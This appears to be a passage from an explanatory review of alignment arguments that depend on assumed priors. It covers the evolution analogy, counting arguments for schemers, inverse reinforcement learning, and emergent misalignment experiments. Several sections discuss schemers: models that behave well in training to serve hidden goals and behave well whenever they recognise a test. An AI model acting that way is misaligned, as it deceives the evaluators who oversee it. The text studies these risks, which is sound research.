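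To study values that fine-tuning does teach, the researchers could instead train fresh copies on examples of hiding mistakes in one subject, with characters who use the unusual name, and count how many examples each copy needs before it hides mistakes in other subjects. If the first model needs 100 and the third needs 1,000, the difference in their pretraining is equivalent to about 900 examples. This would measure the combined effect of teaching and selection, which probably occur together in practice.

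In a similar experiment, Tice and colleagues tested whether models pretrained on stories of good AI would resist emergent misalignment, and found that they did not. Fine-tuning could still select characters according to their prior probability, even though making good AI characters more common didn't help, because the ordinary text still contained plenty of villains and good stories don't make a narrow kind of villain any more likely than a general one. The proposed experiment would avoid this problem by changing the link between traits. Each of their models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, so three models of that size would need about 60,000.

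## Arguments about values that depend on assumed priors

Researchers can't yet run such experiments on the more capable systems that worry them most, so they also rely on general arguments. Three especially influential ones are an analogy with human evolution, a count of the goals that fit a system's training, and a proof about inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. Each depends on an assumption about priors that researchers can't derive from the data.

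### The analogy with evolution

Inclusive genetic fitness measures, roughly, how well an individual passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares it to the target of a training process. His argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured traits that raised fitness.
2. It produced people who want food, sex and other things that used to raise fitness, but who don't want fitness itself.
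3. People who came to understand fitness didn't adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good meals.
4. Training shapes a network much as selection shaped people, by favouring whatever scores well.
5. So a network may also come to want things that merely accompanied a high score, and go on wanting them once it is capable enough to tell the difference.

Soares expects skill to carry over to new situations better than goals do. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, and he sees nothing similar that would lead a learner to the goals people intend. His argument therefore assumes that the learner has no strong inductive bias towards those goals.

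Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between selection and training. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a jump in capabilities that good behaviour does not keep up with. Selection changes genomes, and each genome sets up a brain that then learns on its own. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one slight change to the mix of genes in the same time. Reward and prediction error drive the brain's learning, and neither includes fitness.

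Pope also points out that modern people have learned in the modern world since birth, rather than growing up in the ancestral environment and then moving. Comparing them with ancestral people is like comparing two CoinRun agents trained from scratch on different levels. If the two agents behaved differently, that wouldn't show that either had failed to generalize.

Pope's objection removes the best reason to treat human history as a case of goal misgeneralization. It doesn't refute the weaker point that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want something else, even after those minds understand what it selected for. Pope thinks forecasts about AI shouldn't cite evolution at all, because we understand evolution's mechanism and it doesn't apply to AI. Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most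 arguments from comparable cases. On the other side, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises a later version of the analogy, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, because it offers no theory that data could refute.

### Innate drives and learned values

If people learn most of their values during their lives, it is unclear what the genome contributes. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that the genome can't specify most values directly. Genes can connect a circuit to cells in predictable places, such as those carrying signals from the retina, so they could build a crude detector for cute faces and attach a reward to it. But a concept like death or family forms through learning, and genes can't specify in advance where in the brain that concept will form. People who are blind from birth develop very different functional brain areas, so their concept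 of a person is probably in a different place. They still care about other people.

Turner concludes that the genome supplies fairly simple rewards and ways of learning, from which more complex values develop. He first put the chance that the genome has some workaround for making people care about others below 4 percent. He later put the chance that genes directly reach several interesting mental events at 8 percent, and then at 3 percent.

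Commenters suggested two ways around the obstacle. First, older systems that regulate the body already compute complicated states such as hunger and signal them to the brain. Second, a crude innate detector may be enough if it picks out the right thing early in life and learning then takes over, as when chicks learn to recognise their mother.

Core knowledge would weaken Turner's argument further. If infants have innate systems for representing agents and social partners, genes could attach rewards to something richer than raw sensation. But the evidence that these two systems are innate is weaker than the evidence for innate systems representing number and objects.

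In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) offers a closer analogy than the one to evolution. He compares the genome to the code for training an agent, a person's innate drives to the reward function in that code, and a lifetime of learning to the training run. The code can be much shorter than a description of what it produces. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

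Byrnes illustrates this with a fable about Ev, a designer who gives people drives that make them reproduce successfully in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, then leaves them alone until today. People still like sweet food, but they get it from ice cream and cola. They explore video games instead of their surroundings, and some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev chose the rewards herself, so Pope's objection to the evolution analogy doesn't apply to her, but the results still surprise her. Developers have an important advantage over Ev because they can inspect a system and correct it as it learns.

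These accounts have different implications for a machine that has no hunger, pain or need for company. Soares's view gives little reason to expect its goals to resemble human ones. Pope thinks a model gets its values mostly from its training data, so it could learn human values without human drives. Turner's argument suggests that simple rewards can produce concern for others, but not that other rewards would. Byrnes traces people's most cherished values to social instincts, which suggests that developers who train a machine mainly by reward might have to design an equivalent.

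Language models don't fit any of these analogies well. They first learn to predict text written by people with all the human drives, so they can imitate kindness without having the drives behind it. The pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that the prior from this text affects later behaviour. Whether it would survive much longer training by reward has to be tested, and can't be settled by analogy.

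### Counting the goals that fit

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* gives a careful version of another argument. A *schemer* is a system that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal later. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now.
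3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers.
4. Training is about equally likely to produce any of the systems that score well.
5. So training will probably produce a schemer.

The fourth step is a uniform prior, like the one in the no-free-lunch theorem. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument without this prior. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this reasoning is "not especially principled".

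Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody about a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit a set of 992 training examples perfectly, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to almost every other question. Networks do learn to add, which would almost never happen if training were equally likely to produce any of these functions.

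Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on other data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained some networks to do this, and those networks did no better than chance on new cases. In the same experiment, ordinary training produced a network that was right 98.5 percent of the time.

The parody refutes arguments that count every function equally. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the argument should count parameter settings, the sets of weights a network can have. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalize.

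An invented example shows how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose 1,026 goals fit an agent's training in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right. One goal is to get the coin, and another is to go right. The remaining 1,024 are contrived, such as getting the coin unless there is a purple enemy, which no training level contained. Suppose also that a million parameter settings each produce one of these goals.

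| Goal | Description length | Parameter settings | Chance if all goals count equally | Chance if weighted by length | Chance if weighted by settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 10 bits | 600,000 | 0.1% | 17% | 60% |
| Go right | 8 bits | 297,600 | 0.1% | 67% | 30% |
| All contrived goals together | 20 bits each | 100 each | 99.8% | 17% | 10% |

Counting every goal equally predicts a bizarre goal. Weighting goals by description length, which halves a goal's probability for each extra bit, predicts a simple but unintended one. Weighting them by parameter settings predicts the intended one. In the real experiment, the agent learned to move right, but changing just a few training levels greatly reduced the failure. That would be very surprising if contrived goals had most of the probability.

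In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes argues that weighting by length is itself a way of counting. Of all 20-bit strings, 4,096 begin with a given 8-bit description and 1,024 with a given 10-bit one, because the remaining bits can be anything. Counting strings therefore gives shorter descriptions more weight, so the dispute is about what to count.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point using Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. There is no right answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

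Researchers can study the choice of prior directly in neural networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues examined networks that learn true-or-false functions of seven inputs. There are 2^128 such functions. Random parameter settings produced simple functions much more often than complex ones, by enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. When they chose initial weights that made the outputs vary chaotically with the inputs, this bias toward simple functions weakened and the networks generalized less well.

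This is good evidence against counting all possibilities equally, but it doesn't show that training will favour the intended goal. The functions were tiny, and a simple function from inputs to outputs isn't the same as a goal with a short description. The simplest goal may also be the wrong one, as "go right" was. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that pretraining also affects what a large model learns easily.

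A preference for simplicity could even favour schemers. Byrnes gives the example of a system that wants as much blackness as possible, a goal that is shorter to describe than helpfulness. If the system understands its situation, it has a reason to behave well throughout training, so this goal also fits the data. He agrees that counting arguments are negligible evidence if strategic scheming is unlikely for other reasons, and says that the CoinRun agents were far from capable of it.

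Belrose and Pope reply that scheming takes extra reasoning, which would be hard to fit into networks that behave like collections of shallow ones. Their argument is less reassuring for models that can write out long chains of reasoning before acting.

Belrose and Pope also deny that a system has a goal separate from its behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at other small black dots, and in their view there need be no further fact about which of the two it is really after. Even if they are right, it still matters which behaviour training favours, because an agent that gets the coin and one that goes right behave differently on new levels. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. To support such a low figure, they need positive evidence about the biases of capable networks, and showing that we shouldn't treat all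 possible goals as equally likely doesn't provide it.

### Inferring wants from behaviour

Another approach is to have a machine work out what people want from what they do, a method known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour and a preference for simplicity aren't enough:

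1. What a person does depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions, including their mistakes.
2. An observer sees only the actions.
3. Any set of wants can explain any behaviour, given a suitable account of the person's mistakes.
4. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest possible one.
5. So the observer needs further assumptions about what people want or how they err.

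A person's behaviour can be modelled as *p*(*R*), where the reward function *R* represents what they want and the planner *p* represents how they act on it. Suppose Maria drinks tea six evenings a week and sleeps well, but on Fridays she drinks coffee and lies awake. At least five explanations fit this behaviour.

| What Maria wants | How she chooses | What a machine should serve her |
|---|---|---|
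| To sleep | Well, except on Fridays | Tea every evening |
| Exactly what she picks each evening | Perfectly | Tea, with coffee on Fridays |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything |
| The opposite of what she picks each evening | As badly as possible | Coffee, with tea on Fridays |
| To lie awake | Badly, except on Fridays | Coffee every evening |

More observation won't help, because all five predict the same choice every evening. To show that simplicity doesn't help either, Armstrong and Mindermann start from the simplest explanation that fits. Running its planner on its reward function gives Maria's behaviour, and a few more instructions turn this into "she wants exactly what she picks". If *c* is the length of those extra instructions and *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, then

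*K*(absurd explanation) ≤ *K*(simplest explanation) + *c*.

The same method produces the explanations in which she wants nothing or always chooses as badly as possible. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the first row gives the last row. The two reversals cancel out, and describing them takes only a few more bits.

They prove these results for any programming language in which such operations are short. They also conjecture that a reasonable explanation of a human is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify every bias in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

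The conjecture is easier to dispute than the proof. The shortest program that reproduces Maria's behaviour may have to represent her wants and her planning. In that case, the absurd explanations contain the reasonable one and can't be much simpler. But this wouldn't rule out the reversed explanation. If the two reversals add five bits, a simplicity prior favours the explanation that she wants to sleep over the one that she wants to lie awake by only 32 to 1, and using another reasonable programming language could change that ratio.

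Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming a model of how people choose, often one in which they choose well apart from random errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that real human data differ observably from what such models produce. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents whose preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer, such as someone who plans to save next month's pay but spends it when it arrives. Even with a suitable model of such agents, inverse reinforcement learning can't learn enough from their behaviour to identify the best policy for them.

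*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of whether experiments in different environments can identify people's preferences. But these experiments also need some assumption about planning, because Maria's five explanations could be extended to fit her behaviour in any new environment.

Fairly modest assumptions may be enough to infer what Maria wants. If people get what they want more often than its opposite, she probably doesn't want to lie awake. If they usually want something and their wants don't change with the day of the week, she probably wants to sleep. But these assumptions can be wrong. Maria may enjoy staying up late on Fridays, in which case a machine that always serves tea acts against her wishes on those nights. Asking her would help only if people usually mean what they say, which is another assumption.

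Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that people attribute preferences to others partly to satisfy them, and the most plausible attribution for that purpose may not be the simplest one for predicting behavior.

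An agent's internal workings can provide evidence about its values that its actions don't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win and judge from the cards that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from how confident he seems that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but her algorithm would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. Interpreting the algorithm still requires knowing what each variable stands for.

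A language model has learned a great deal from text about how people interpret one another, so it might correctly infer why Maria drinks coffee on Fridays. This would be consistent with the theorem, because the text describes many of the assumptions people share. But developers would still have to decide whether a machine should act on those assumptions, and a model that can infer what Maria wants won't necessarily help her get it.

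### Whether values generalize as well as skill

The best case for optimism is that people can judge outcomes they don't know how to bring about. For example, someone can oppose the release of an engineered plague without knowing how to make one. Byrnes attributes this argument to Pope and Beren Millidge. If a system learns such judgments, they could guide it in situations far beyond its current abilities, and it could ask a person when unsure. Pope also compared eight alignment methods with eleven recent technical advances and expected no combination to interfere catastrophically.

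The best argument against expecting values to generalize well starts from the fact that experience corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. Plans based on false beliefs tend to fail almost anywhere, which exposes the error, but a plan for the wrong goal can succeed. Byrnes adds that a highly capable system would create unfamiliar situations for itself by inventing options that nobody considered during training, as people did when they invented birth control. He accepts that a robust motive to help could guide a system in many new situations, but he leans towards pessimism because he doubts whether training would produce a motive that robust.

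Bayes' rule shows when success at new tasks is evidence of intended values:

P(intended | success) / P(other | success) = [P(success | intended) / P(success | other)] × [P(intended) / P(other)].

If a system with another goal would succeed just as often, the fraction in square brackets, which compares the two success rates, is 1, and success provides no evidence about which goal a system has. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore reveal very little about a model's values, since models with very different goals could have reason to win the games. Soares similarly argues that a model can learn to answer moral questions correctly, as it learns to answer other questions, whatever its goals are.

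Success is evidence about an agent's goal when different goals require different actions. Suppose an agent whose goal is the coin gets it on 95 percent of levels where the coin has been moved. In the repeat of the CoinRun experiment, an agent without that goal got it on 55.5 percent. Each success then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by about 1.7, and ten in a row multiply them by about 216. Testing an agent in new situations can therefore provide strong evidence against a particular unintended goal.

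Passing a test provides no evidence against a schemer that recognises the test and behaves exactly as a well-intentioned system would. If the odds against such a schemer were 100 to 1 before the test, they are still 100 to 1 afterwards.
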